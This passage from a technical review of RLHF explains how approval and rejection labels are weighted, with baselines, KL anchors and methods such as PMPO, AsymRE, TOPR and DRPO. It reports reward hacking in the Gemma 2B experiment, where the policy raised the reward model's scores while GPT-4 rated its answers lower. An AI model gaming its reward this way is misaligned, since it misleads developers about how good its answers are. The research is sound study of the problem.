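Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, looked for an asymmetry in human judgements instead of in training. In their two datasets, people had compared pairs of answers on a seven-level scale, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Their reward models learned a score for each answer and a set of thresholds that divided the difference between two scores into the seven levels.

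In the symmetric version, the thresholds for "better" and "worse" were mirror images, so three numbers determined all six. In the asymmetric version, the model learned all six separately, because people might use strong criticism more readily than strong praise. The researchers trained both versions from three base models on each dataset and tested them on two benchmarks. The symmetric version had the higher overall score in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

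This doesn't imply that a thumbs up and a thumbs down deserve equal weight. When a person compares two answers, "A is much better than B" and "B is much worse than A" are the same judgement, so symmetry is almost built into the task. Ratings of a single answer have no such equivalence. The asymmetric version could also have learned symmetric thresholds if they fitted best, so its lower scores may reflect training difficulties more than human judgement.

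### Why the studies disagree

Ethayarajh and colleagues got their best results by weighting approvals and rejections equally, while Zhu and colleagues gave approvals a weight of 0.1 and Zeng and colleagues recommend about 0.2. These weights differ partly because they were applied to different quantities. Zhu and colleagues applied theirs to raw labels, so the balance changed as the model improved. When the model answers 75% of problems correctly, a weight of 0.1 gives approvals 30% as much total influence as rejections, and at 91% the two are about equal. Zeng and colleagues applied theirs after GRPO had balanced the totals, so approvals had 20% as much influence as rejections throughout training.

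The studies also measured success differently. A low approval weight preserves variety in a model's answers, which raises the chance that at least one of many attempts is correct. On a single attempt at MATH, Zhu and colleagues' weighting only matched PPO. The KTO scores count one answer per problem, so variety brought no benefit there. Even so, a model that has lost all variety may have less to learn from in later training.

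Another difference is that a checker always gives the same output the same label, while people disagree. Changing the weights on a checker's labels therefore changes how hard training pushes an answer, but not the direction. With a fixed set of human labels, changing the weights can also reverse the direction. In KTO, an approval weight of 0.1 puts the cut-off at 91%, whether or not there are equal numbers of approvals and rejections. The lenient raters in the earlier example approve 90% of good outputs, so training would push down a typical good answer. None of these studies varied the weights on labels that people had given to a chatbot's single answers, and a weight that works with a checker could do real harm with such labels.

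Finally, the models were at different stages. Zhu and colleagues began with a model that already solved most of the MATH problems, while Ethayarajh and colleagues took a model that had just finished supervised fine-tuning and trained it on answers written by other models. Approving such an answer can teach the model to write something it would rarely have produced, but rejecting one can't. Approvals should therefore matter more, relative to rejections, the less often the model produces good answers.

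This suggests changing the weights over the course of training, but the proposals differ on how. Zhu and colleagues suggest training on rejections alone as a warm-up and then adding approvals. EAPO uses approvals from the start and reduces their weight when the policy's entropy falls, which tends to happen later in ordinary training.

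## Keeping rejections from damaging the model

Training on rejections can damage a model in a way that training on approvals can't, whatever weights a developer chooses. A log-probability can't rise above zero, so approvals have less and less effect as the model becomes certain of the approved outputs. But a log-probability has no lower limit. If the loss decreases as a rejected output's log-probability falls, training can keep reducing the loss by lowering that log-probability, even after the model has stopped writing that output.

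### Why stored rejections keep pushing

With a softmax policy, one rejection of an output that has probability $\pi$ lowers its logit by $1-\pi$ times the step size. When training reuses a stored label, this decrease grows as the output becomes rarer. When training samples new outputs from the policy for every update, the rejected output appears only a fraction $\pi$ of the time, so the average decrease is $\pi(1-\pi)$ times the step size, which approaches zero as the output becomes rarer.

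| Probability of the rejected output | Push from a stored label | Average push with fresh outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Huo, Wang and colleagues prove in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) that training repeatedly on one stored rejection lowers the output's logit at a nearly constant rate and its probability exponentially. Further training on that rejection can do harm even when the output already has a one-in-a-billion chance, because a language model computes all its logits from shared weights, so each update also changes outputs that nobody rejected.

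*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) showed the damage on GSM8K's mathematics problems. Llama 3 8B wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a program gave each solution a reward of +1 or −1. The researchers then trained the model on this fixed set without a KL penalty. Plain REINFORCE improved accuracy at first, but the model collapsed as it moved away from the version that had written the solutions. By the end, most of its outputs lacked the phrase "The answer is", which the program needed to find the answer.

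PPO didn't collapse, but it made little progress. It clips its updates, so a good answer stops affecting the model once its probability has risen by more than a set fraction, here 20%, and a bad answer stops once its probability has fallen by that much. Most of the stored answers soon passed those limits. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) find in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* that clipping does more to keep GRPO stable than its correction for old data does, and that developers can often set much wider limits.

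Huo and colleagues prove that training on stored data can settle at a stable point if approvals have more total weight than rejections. In that case, rejections move the policy past the point that approvals alone would reach, which may or may not improve it. If the totals are equal, the policy generally keeps drifting. If rejections have more weight, no stable point exists.

In that last case, a rejected answer can gain probability. Suppose a developer has labels for another model's answers to the question about Australia's capital, with six rejections of "Sydney", one of "Melbourne", and no approvals. The current policy gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95, "Canberra" 0.04 and "Melbourne" 0.01. Each rejection of "Sydney" lowers its logit by only 0.05, while the single rejection of "Melbourne" raises it by 0.95. In total, the logit of "Sydney" rises by 0.65 and that of "Canberra" by only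 0.28. With fresh outputs from the current policy, "Sydney" would come up 95 times for every "Melbourne", and the logit of "Sydney" would fall.

KTO avoids the worst damage from rejections because its S-shaped loss almost stops pushing down a rejected output that is already far below the reference point. Methods that multiply a log-probability directly by a reward need some other protection.

### A KL penalty for the rejections

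A KL penalty can anchor the policy to the reference model. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, derived a method in which the penalty follows from the rejections themselves. They call it PMPO, after MPO, an earlier reinforcement learning algorithm. The derivation has three steps:

1. Take the reference model's outputs and keep each one in proportion to its chance of approval. This gives a target distribution

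$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, p(\text{approve} \mid x, y),$$

where $Z$ is the share of the reference model's outputs that people would approve.

2. Train the policy to imitate the target by maximising the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over outputs drawn from $q$. With approval labels, this simply raises the log-probability of approved outputs.

3. Every output is either approved or rejected, so replace $p(\text{approve} \mid x,y)$ with $1 - p(\text{reject} \mid x,y)$. The same objective becomes

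$$\frac{1}{Z}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[p(\text{reject} \mid x,y)\, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]\Big).$$

The first term raises the log-probability of the reference model's outputs, and the second lowers the log-probability of rejected outputs. Up to a constant, the first term equals $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. This KL penalty appears only in the version written with rejections, because approved outputs can be imitated directly, whereas rejections only specify what to remove from a distribution that must come from elsewhere.

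This penalty measures the divergence in the opposite direction from usual. In the first three-answer example, the reference model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.4. If the policy dropped "Sydney" completely and kept the other answers in proportion, the usual KL divergence would be only 0.51. The reversed divergence would be infinite, because it averages over what the reference model writes. It therefore grows without limit as the policy stops producing an output the reference model produces, which can offset the unlimited gain from lowering a rejected output's probability.

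The full objective combines both kinds of label:

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{approved}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

The parameter $\alpha$ divides the weight between approvals and rejections, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the anchor. Training uses only approvals when $\alpha$ is 1 and only rejections when it is 0.

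#### How strong the anchor has to be

The derivation also gives an exact value for $\beta$ when training uses only rejections. It is one divided by the share of the reference model's outputs that people reject, so it is never below 1. Abdolmaleki and colleagues instead use a single constant for all prompts.

Suppose the reference model gives "Canberra" 0.5, "Sydney" 0.4 and "I don't know" 0.1, and people reject only "Sydney". The exact value is 1/0.4, or 2.5. If training uses only these rejections and continues until the probabilities stop changing, the policy ends up as follows:

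| $\beta$ | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 2.5 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With an anchor strength of 2.5, training removes "Sydney" and leaves the other two answers in their original ratio of 5 to 1. A stronger anchor leaves "Sydney" with some probability, and a weaker one starts to remove an answer that nobody rejected. Below 1, rejections outweigh the anchor and the policy ends up with a single answer, which would be "I don't know" if the policy had strongly favoured it at the start.

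#### PMPO in practice

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested PMPO on simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk. The policy proposed four actions in each situation, and a learned value function, not a person, ranked them. The best two counted as approved and the other two as rejected. They tried values of $\beta$ from 0 to 2. Training on rejections alone worked only with $\beta$ above about 1, as the derivation suggests, and could quickly collapse without the penalty. Training on approvals alone gave similar results at every value. Training on both generally needed $\beta$ above 0.5 for the best results.

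In another test, a robot arm had to stack objects. The researchers had 140,000 recorded attempts from an earlier training run, and a learned value function labelled the steps of the first 40,000 as approved or rejected. They didn't have the probabilities of the policies that made the recordings, so they estimated the KL term by imitating all 140,000 attempts.

| Training signal | Average reward |
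|---|---|
| Imitation of all attempts | 24 |
| Imitation and approvals | 26 |
| Approvals only | 27 |
| Imitation and rejections | 77 |
| Imitation, approvals and rejections | 93 |

The rejections accounted for most of the improvement, but the researchers say they built the dataset to make the effect strong. Many of the early attempts were failures, and the rejections stopped the policy from copying them. Rejections would presumably have less to correct in a dataset with few bad examples.

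The researchers also trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on human preference pairs approved two and rejected two. Training on rejections alone worked if $\beta$ was high enough. Training on both labels raised the reward fastest but also caused reward hacking soonest. Partway through training, the reward model's scores stayed high while GPT-4 began to rate the answers lower. The KL penalty prevents the collapse that rejections can cause, but it can't correct a reward model's mistakes.

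The penalty needs an accurate estimate of the KL divergence. For a language model, the developer can compute the divergence at each token from the full probability distributions of the trained model and the reference model, but this means running the reference model during training. Le Roux and colleagues also object that KL penalties slow learning and add a setting to tune.

### Lowering the baseline

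A developer can instead give rejections less weight when the outputs come from an older model. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, do this by changing the baseline. Their method, AsymRE, updates the policy in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[(r(y) - V)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the model that wrote the outputs, $V$ is the baseline, and $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$ is the change in the model's weights that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest.

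If an approved output has a reward of 1 and a rejected one has 0, a baseline of $V$ gives each approval a weight of $1 - V$ and each rejection a weight of $V$. Training ignores rejections when $V$ is 0 and approvals when $V$ is 1. The two labels have equal total weight when $V$ equals the average reward of the stored outputs, which is the baseline that GRPO uses. Training on old data also stops being stable at that value.

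Arnal and colleagues study a policy with a separate logit for every output. They prove that if the baseline is below the average reward, training converges to a policy at least as good as the one that generated the data, and the trained policy usually keeps several different outputs. Raising the baseline reduces the number of outputs it keeps. Once the baseline reaches the average reward, the trained policy usually keeps only one output, and if the baseline is above the average, the trained policy can be worse than the one that generated the data.

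A small example shows how this removes good answers. Suppose the older model answered "Canberra" 50% of the time, "Canberra, in the ACT" 20% and "Sydney" 30%, and people approve the first two, so the average reward is 0.7. With a baseline of 0, training keeps the two approved answers in their original proportions, 71% and 29%. With a baseline of 0.5, the longer answer falls to 12.5%, and with a baseline of about 0.57 or higher, it disappears.

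The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on the MATH problems, using a program that checked the answers and gave rewards of +1 or −1. They replaced the model that wrote the solutions with the current policy only every 250 steps. Accuracy tended to improve as the baseline approached the average reward from below, but collapsed when the baseline reached or passed it. All seven Llama runs with the baseline at the average collapsed, while seven with the baseline 0.1 lower were much more stable.

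A shift of 0.1 is small. If half the solutions to a problem are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 1.1 and each wrong one a weight of 0.9. In AsymRE, Arnal and colleagues lower the baseline, which favours approvals, although *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists AsymRE among methods that favour rejections.

AsymRE learned faster than GRPO from old data and reached higher accuracy, though Arnal and colleagues say that more tests are needed. In an outside comparison in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), AsymRE averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics tests and GRPO averaged 46.4%. AsymRE did better on four of the tests, including MATH and GSM8K, but worse on the three from the AMC and AIME competitions, so its advantage may depend on how hard the problems are.

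### When the baseline changes the solution

Textbooks usually present the baseline as a way to reduce *variance*, the random variation between updates from different samples. This is accurate when the outputs are sampled from the current policy. Subtracting a constant from every reward pushes down the log-probability of each output in proportion to how often the policy produces it. These pushes cancel on average because the probabilities of all outputs must sum to one.

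When a model trains on stored outputs, the effects of raising every reward by 0.1 (or, equivalently, lowering the baseline by 0.1) don't cancel out. The change adds a small amount of training to imitate the model that wrote the data, a result that Le Roux et al. and Yao et al. each derive. PMPO's KL penalty similarly trains the model to imitate the reference model. If the reference model wrote the stored outputs, lowering the baseline and adding PMPO's penalty are the same remedy.

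*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) works out exactly when the baseline matters. A sound update should leave the best possible policy unchanged, and the paper proves that only two approaches can do this for stored outputs.

*Importance weighting* multiplies each output's update by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the model that generated it. This treats old outputs as if the current model had generated them, so the baseline again affects only the variance. But the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 500 tokens has become 1% more likely, the answer's ratio is about 145. A few answers can then dominate an update, which makes the method impractical for long text.

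The other approach subtracts the usual KL penalty from each output's reward and uses the average penalised reward of the stored outputs as the baseline. In the first three-answer example, the rewards were 0.9 for "Canberra", 0.2 for "Sydney" and 0.4 for "I don't know". With a penalty weight of 1, the best policy gives them probabilities of 0.66, 0.26 and 0.08. At that policy, every answer has the same penalised reward (its reward minus its log-ratio) of 0.625, so the baseline is also 0.625 regardless of which model wrote the data. Every answer then has an advantage of zero, and training stops.

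Any baseline other than the average reward changes where training ends. With a baseline of 0.525, every stored answer would still have an advantage of +0.1, so the policy would move towards the model that wrote the data. Without the KL penalty, even the average reward fails the test, which fits the collapses that Arnal and colleagues saw.

Cao and colleagues also explain why a lower baseline can be worth its bias. Stored data contains little evidence about outputs that the older model rarely wrote, so a policy may overestimate their quality. Imitating the data guards against this. Their guarantee requires data that covers every policy the model might learn if the baseline is the average. With a lower baseline, the trained policy should do nearly as well as any policy the data covers, even if the data doesn't cover the rest. The shift should shrink to about a tenth of its size with 100 times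 as many prompts.

Balancing rewards also doesn't fully balance the loss. According to *ASymPO* (2026), approved and rejected answers can have very different log-probabilities once the policy has moved away from the model that wrote the answers. Their contributions to the loss then stop cancelling, even though their advantages still add up to zero.

### Fading out old rejections

A lower baseline weakens every rejection, including those of mistakes the model still makes. Le Roux and colleagues weaken a rejection only as its output becomes less likely. Their method, TOPR, gives each update the weight

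$$w(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if approved} \\ \min\!\left(1,\ \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\right) & \text{if rejected,} \end{cases}$$

and multiplies it by the reward. If the older model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.4 and the current policy gives it 0.04, a rejection has a tenth of its original strength. This restores the fading that fresh outputs provide. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the weight on a rejection must be able to fall all the way to zero, because any higher minimum would again let training improve the loss forever.

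Approvals keep their full weight. If training scaled them down like rejections, approved answers that the policy rarely writes would have almost no effect, and the policy has the most to learn from those answers.

A rejection's weight falls quickly on long answers. If each token in a 200-token answer becomes 2% less likely, the rejection keeps less than 2% of its weight. This protects the model, but the rejection may lose its effect before the model has learned much from it. TOPR also requires the probability that the older model assigned to each answer, so a developer would have to record it or keep the old model.

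On GSM8K, TOPR kept improving the model where plain REINFORCE collapsed, and it did better than training on the correct solutions alone. The researchers also compared TOPR with ordinary importance weighting on a harder dataset, in which 60% of the solutions were wrong, and loosened the usual limit on update size. TOPR still improved the model, while ordinary importance weighting raised the share of outputs without a usable answer from 12% before training to 31%.

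Le Roux and colleagues then varied the baseline to find the best balance between the labels. Performance was highest when correct solutions made up 10% to 20% of the total weight. If half the solutions are correct, reaching 10% takes a baseline of 0.8, which gives a wrong solution nine times the weight of a correct one. The advice for AsymRE is the opposite, to keep the total weight of rejections below that of approvals. The difference makes sense because TOPR reduces a rejection's weight as the model becomes less likely to produce the rejected solution, so rejections can start with a high weight, whereas AsymRE never reduces it.

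#### Using distance from the current policy

Huo and colleagues' method, DRPO, measures how far an output is from the current policy. For a language model, the distance $D$ is the negative log-probability of an answer, averaged over its tokens. Approvals keep their full weight, and a rejection has the weight

$$w(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D \le \tau \\ \exp\!\big(-\lambda (D - \tau)/c\big) & \text{if } D > \tau. \end{cases}$$

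The threshold $\tau$ sets where the weakening begins, and $\lambda$ and $c$ set how fast it proceeds. The developer doesn't need the older model's probabilities. TOPR's formula is a special case in which the threshold for each answer is its negative log-probability under the older model.

Huo and colleagues used a simple simulated task with a known best action to test whether the damage comes from rejections of actions far from the current policy. Removing or capping these distant rejections prevented the collapses, whereas most still occurred when rejections of actions close to the policy were removed. As they gradually increased the total weight of rejections, performance rose above what approvals alone achieved, then fell and finally collapsed.

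The problem is less severe for language models than it was in that task. The policy there chose from a continuous range of actions, where the push from a rejection grows without limit as the action gets farther away. For a language model's logits, the push levels off at the step size.

For their language test, the researchers used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct repeatedly on a fixed set of right and wrong answers that a program had checked.

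| Method | Solved with the most likely answer | Solved in 8 attempts | Valid expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AsymRE | 6.8% | 14.4% | 99.5% |
| TOPR variant | 7.5% | 14.4% | 99.1% |
| DPO | 2.3% | 8.5% | 66.2% |
| DRPO | 7.6% | 15.7% | 99.4% |

DPO's low share of valid expressions shows that repeatedly training on old rejections can damage a model's basic abilities. The other methods' results differ little, and the TOPR variant isn't an exact copy of the original method. In separate runs with two random seeds, models trained only on approvals solved 14.0% of puzzles within eight attempts, so even the best way of using rejections added less than 2 percentage points in this experiment.

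### Why strong rejections can still work

Zhu and colleagues weighted each approval a tenth as much as each rejection, and their models learned well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63% of the MATH problems before training, so on similar problems rejections would have started with about six times the total weight of approvals. Huo and colleagues' analysis implies that training on stored data has no stable point at that ratio.

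Zhu and colleagues' model, by contrast, kept writing new solutions. Once a mistake became rare, the model was seldom penalized for it, and as the model improved, a smaller share of its answers were wrong. A developer can therefore weight rejections heavily when the current model writes the outputs, but needs an anchor, a lower baseline or fading weights when an older model wrote them.

Rejections can still damage a model trained on fresh outputs. Decugis and colleagues trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 programming problems, using a program to check the answers. Giving rejections more total weight than approvals made the models learn faster at first. Later, their rewards fell, their answers became less varied, and ordinary GRPO caught up.

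The researchers found that most of the change in the 7-billion-parameter model's weights was in the final layer. A single direction accounted for 78% to 96% of the change in that layer, compared with about 61% when the labels had equal weight. They suggest that wrong answers differ in so many ways that their individual lessons cancel out, and the model learns only the lessons they share, such as avoiding words that don't belong in code.

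Their method, FADE, therefore starts by giving approvals and rejections equal total weight, then increases the weight of rejections once the policy's entropy falls below a target. It reached its best single-attempt accuracy 20,000 steps sooner than the best fixed weighting on the smaller model, and 2,000 steps sooner on the larger one. Like EAPO, FADE gives rejections more weight late in training, whereas Zhu and colleagues suggest starting with them.

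Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels usually count as stored data, because the model has often changed by the time a developer has collected enough of them, and training may reuse each label many times. The range of weights that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO suits such data because it gives approvals at least as much total weight as rejections.

People also sometimes reject good answers by mistake, which does lasting harm if training keeps applying the rejection at full strength. Under TOPR or DRPO, the rejection's effect fades as the answer becomes less likely, but neither method can restore the probability the answer has already lost.

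A developer can also train a reward model on stored labels and use it to label the current policy's outputs. This makes strong rejections safer, but the policy can learn to exploit the reward model, as Gemma did.

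## Tying each label to the prompt that was answered

A label records whether an output was approved or rejected as an answer to one particular prompt. "Sydney" should be rejected when the user asked for the capital of Australia and approved when the user asked for its largest city. Training can lose this connection in several ways. Answers to some prompts are approved more easily than answers to others, a reward model can learn to score answers without using the prompt, and users often give their verdict in a later message, mixed with a new request.

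### What cancels in a pair but not in a single label

Suppose part of the reward depends only on the prompt:

$$r_b(x,y) = r_a(x,y) + h(x).$$

The term $h(x)$ is high for a prompt that almost any answer satisfies, such as a request for a birthday greeting, and low for a hard mathematics problem. Both outputs in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so the term cancels:

$$r_b(x,y_w) - r_b(x,y_l) = r_a(x,y_w) - r_a(x,y_l).$$

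The Bradley–Terry formula therefore predicts the same choices from both rewards. The best policy under the KL-penalised objective is also the same, because the extra term multiplies both the weight of every output for that prompt and $Z(x)$ by $e^{h(x)/\beta}$, which cancels.

A single label involves only one reward, so the prompt term $h(x)$ is not removed by subtraction, and the predicted chance of approval is $\sigma(r_a(x,y) + h(x))$. For an output with $r_a(x,y) = 0$, that chance is 90% if $h(x) = 2.2$ and 10% if $h(x) = -2.2$.

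Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a related result for the logistic value function that KTO uses. Two rewards that differ only by a term that depends on the prompt can have the same best policy and predict the same preferences, yet imply different amounts of value for the people who read the outputs. The researchers conclude that fitting preferences well doesn't guarantee that people benefit, and they offer this as a reason to train on value directly. But the same algebra implies a drawback for single labels, because part of what a thumbs up measures depends only on the prompt and can't help a model choose between two answers to it.

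A reward model can fit a prompt's effect on the labels by giving every answer to an easy prompt a higher score, but a policy can't make every answer more likely because its probabilities for each prompt must add up to one. If a developer uses the labels directly in the policy's loss, whichever answers people happened to label get extra credit because the prompt was easy.

### A baseline for each prompt

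For example, an easy prompt and a hard prompt might each have ten labelled outputs. People approve nine outputs for the easy prompt and one for the hard prompt. If an approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, the average over all 20 labels is 0.5.

| Prompt | Baseline | Each approval | Each rejection | Sum over ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Pooled, 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +4 |
| Hard | Pooled, 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −4 |
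| Easy | Its own, 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Hard | Its own, 0.1 | +0.9 | −0.1 | 0 |

The pooled baseline gives an approval the same weight on the easy prompt as on the hard one. With a separate baseline for each prompt, an approval counts nine times as much on the hard prompt as on the easy one, and a rejection counts nine times as much on the easy prompt as on the hard one. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the same imbalance between tasks in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*. Praise is much easier to earn on a simple mathematics problem than on a difficult coding task, which biases training that mixes the two.

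The choice between these baselines changes what the model learns from stored outputs, whereas it affects only the noise with fresh ones. The pooled baseline is 0.4 below the easy prompt's average, so the model learns to imitate the stored answers to that prompt, including the bad one. The same baseline is 0.4 above the hard prompt's average, and rejections there have nine times the total weight of approvals, which leaves training without a stable point. A dataset can therefore be balanced overall but unbalanced in opposite directions on individual prompts.

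KTO doesn't correct for this, because its reference point is one number shared by a whole batch of prompts and changes only the size of each label's effect. With equal weights, KTO pushes an answer up if its approval rate is above 50% and down if it is below, whatever the prompt. Suppose the best answer to a hard prompt gets 30% approval and the others get 5%. KTO pushes them all down, even the best. On an easy prompt where most answers get 95%, it pushes up an answer that gets 80%. A separate baseline for each prompt would reverse both results. KTO's approach can still be better when every common answer to a question is harmful, since pushing them all down means "I don't know" can become more likely.

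A per-prompt baseline requires several labelled outputs for each prompt. With only one label, the average equals the label and the advantage is always zero. Even four labels are often too few. On the easy prompt, all four would be approvals about 66% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from them. A checker or a reward model can label as many outputs as the developer samples, but a chatbot user normally sees only one output per prompt.

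A developer could instead train a separate model to predict a prompt's approval rate from the prompt alone. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) cites work by Hasanaliyev and colleagues that predicts average rewards this way, though to decide which model should answer a prompt.

### When differences between prompts are worth keeping

Removing the prompt's average makes sense when the developer wants to know which answer to a prompt is better, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that it can be a mistake when the developer is choosing which examples to keep from a large dataset.

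The researchers used 378 prompts, each with four answers, from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which one person had rated the helpfulness of each answer from 0 to 4. Six reward models scored the answers, and the researchers kept the 30% that each model scored highest. The kept answers had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model, while a random selection would average 2.83.

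The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of 12 other answers that language models had written to the same prompt. This did not change the ranking of answers to any one prompt, but the average rating of the kept answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Some prompts had better answers than others, and the subtraction removed that information from the scores.

In another experiment, they trained small reward models on the human ratings. One version learned each prompt's average rating as well as the differences between its answers, and another learned only the differences. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version that ignored averages ranked answers to the same prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs correct, compared with 75.3%), but the answers it selected across prompts had ratings 0.118 points lower. Being able to compare answers to the same prompt is evidently not enough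 for selecting answers across prompts. However, a preliminary comparison of models fine-tuned on the two kinds of selection found no difference, so better selection may not produce a better chatbot.

Reward models' raw scores can also vary between prompts in ways that human ratings don't. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset, human ratings hardly varied between prompts after accounting for the variation within prompts, but differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variation in the six reward models' scores.

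Much of that variation comes from the answers themselves. When the researchers replaced every prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond.", the scores still clustered by original prompt, but their correlation with human ratings almost disappeared. Across HelpSteer prompts, the correlation between a reward model's average score and people's average rating was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the original prompts, and between −0.03 and 0.15 with the fixed instruction.

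### Reward models that ignore the prompt

Training a reward model on pairs does little to teach it to use the details of the prompt. Each pair usually contains two answers that appear nowhere else in the data, so the model can often separate the good answer from the bad one by length, tone or fluency.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested whether a published reward model's scores depended on the prompt. They kept the pairs of answers it had trained on and replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset. The gaps between the two answers' rewards stayed centred on their original values, even though the answers no longer matched the prompts.

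The researchers split each reward gap into a *prompt-free* part, which is the same whatever the prompt, and a *prompt-related* part, which is the remainder. They choose the prompt-free part $\Delta r_2$ so that, once it is removed, the reward model has no average preference between the two answers over the prompts that could have produced them:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2) - \Delta r_2(y_1,y_2)\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

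Suppose a reward model scores "Canberra" 3 points above "Sydney" when the prompt asks for Australia's capital, and 1 point above it when the prompt asks for the largest city. If the two prompts are equally likely, the prompt-free gap is the average, 2, and the prompt-related gaps are +1 and −1. Both prompt-related gaps favor the correct answer, but the prompt-free gap outweighs the second one, so the model still scores "Canberra" higher when the prompt asks for the largest city.

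Their remedy is to train the reward model at each step on the pairs with small prompt-free gaps and put the others back for later. If a reward model already prefers the winning answer for reasons unrelated to the prompt, more training on that pair would mainly strengthen that preference.

To test this, Mao and colleagues built a dataset of human preferences in which the preferred answer was the longer one 80% of the time. A reward model trained on this data in the usual way scored 50.6 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. A model trained with the new training order scored 55.8.

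In a second dataset, they copied half the prompts, added a request for the shortest or longest possible answer to each copy, and reversed the preference to match the request. A model that took the prompts into account could have learned both the original and reversed preferences without conflict. The model scored 46.4 with ordinary training, 51.6 with the new order, and 52.0 when trained without the added examples. On 300,000 public preference pairs, the method raised the accuracy of a reward model based on Llama-3-8B from 72% to 82%.

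In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure more directly how closely an answer relates to its prompt. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from an answer. A large error suggests that the answer has little to do with what the user asked. The decoder learns from four answers to each of 20,000 prompts, so it has to rely on what the four have in common rather than the style of any one.

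The decoder's error was lower for an answer that people had preferred than for a longer or more sycophantic rewrite of it in 87.7% of cases. But it was lower for preferred answers than for rejected ones only 48.7% of the time, about the same as chance. The error therefore measures whether an answer responds to the prompt, not whether the answer is good.

The researchers added the error to the Bradley–Terry loss so that the reward model learns to subtract a multiple of it from an answer's score. RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8% for a 9-billion-parameter reward model. In a separate test on helpfulness prompts, an ordinary reward model scored an on-topic answer above one that drifted off topic 50.0% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the new model.

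The method reduced accuracy on safety prompts from 89.7% to 88.2% because a proper refusal has less in common with a harmful request than a harmful answer does. Lu and colleagues limit this loss by switching the term off for the most extreme pairs, about 7% of the data. The decoder's error also doesn't show whether an on-topic answer is false.

Both methods assume that the part of a reward that doesn't depend on the prompt is mostly bias. That isn't always true, since garbled text is a bad answer to almost any prompt. Both were also designed for pairs of answers to the same prompt, where the prompt alone can't help a reward model predict which answer was preferred. With single labels it can help, because the model can learn that birthday greetings get approved and answers to tax questions don't. A classifier trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels can therefore rely on the answer alone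 or the prompt alone. A developer would need to test for both, by changing the prompt while keeping the answer and by changing the answer while keeping the prompt.

### Corrections that arrive in the next message

Many users never press a button but instead write "that's wrong" or "make it shorter". The simplest way to use such a message is to turn it into a label for the previous answer. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this in *WildReward*, using WildChat, a public collection of conversations between real users and ChatGPT. They used a language model to sort the follow-up messages by how satisfied the user seemed, and discarded the unclear ones. This left about 186,000 answers labelled on a four-level scale, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction.

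They trained a reward model on these labels without any preference pairs. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0% on RewardBench, well below the 95.1% of the best model in their comparison. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether superficial style misleads a reward model, it scored 69.7%, while the best of the other models scored 62.8%.

A label discards most of what the user wrote, though. "Make it shorter" doesn't only reject an answer, it also describes a better one.

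#### Writing the better answer

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, turn the correction into a preference pair for the earlier prompt. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads each user message in WildChat and looks for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, using nine criteria for each. It found such signs in about 12.8% of the 148,715 conversations.
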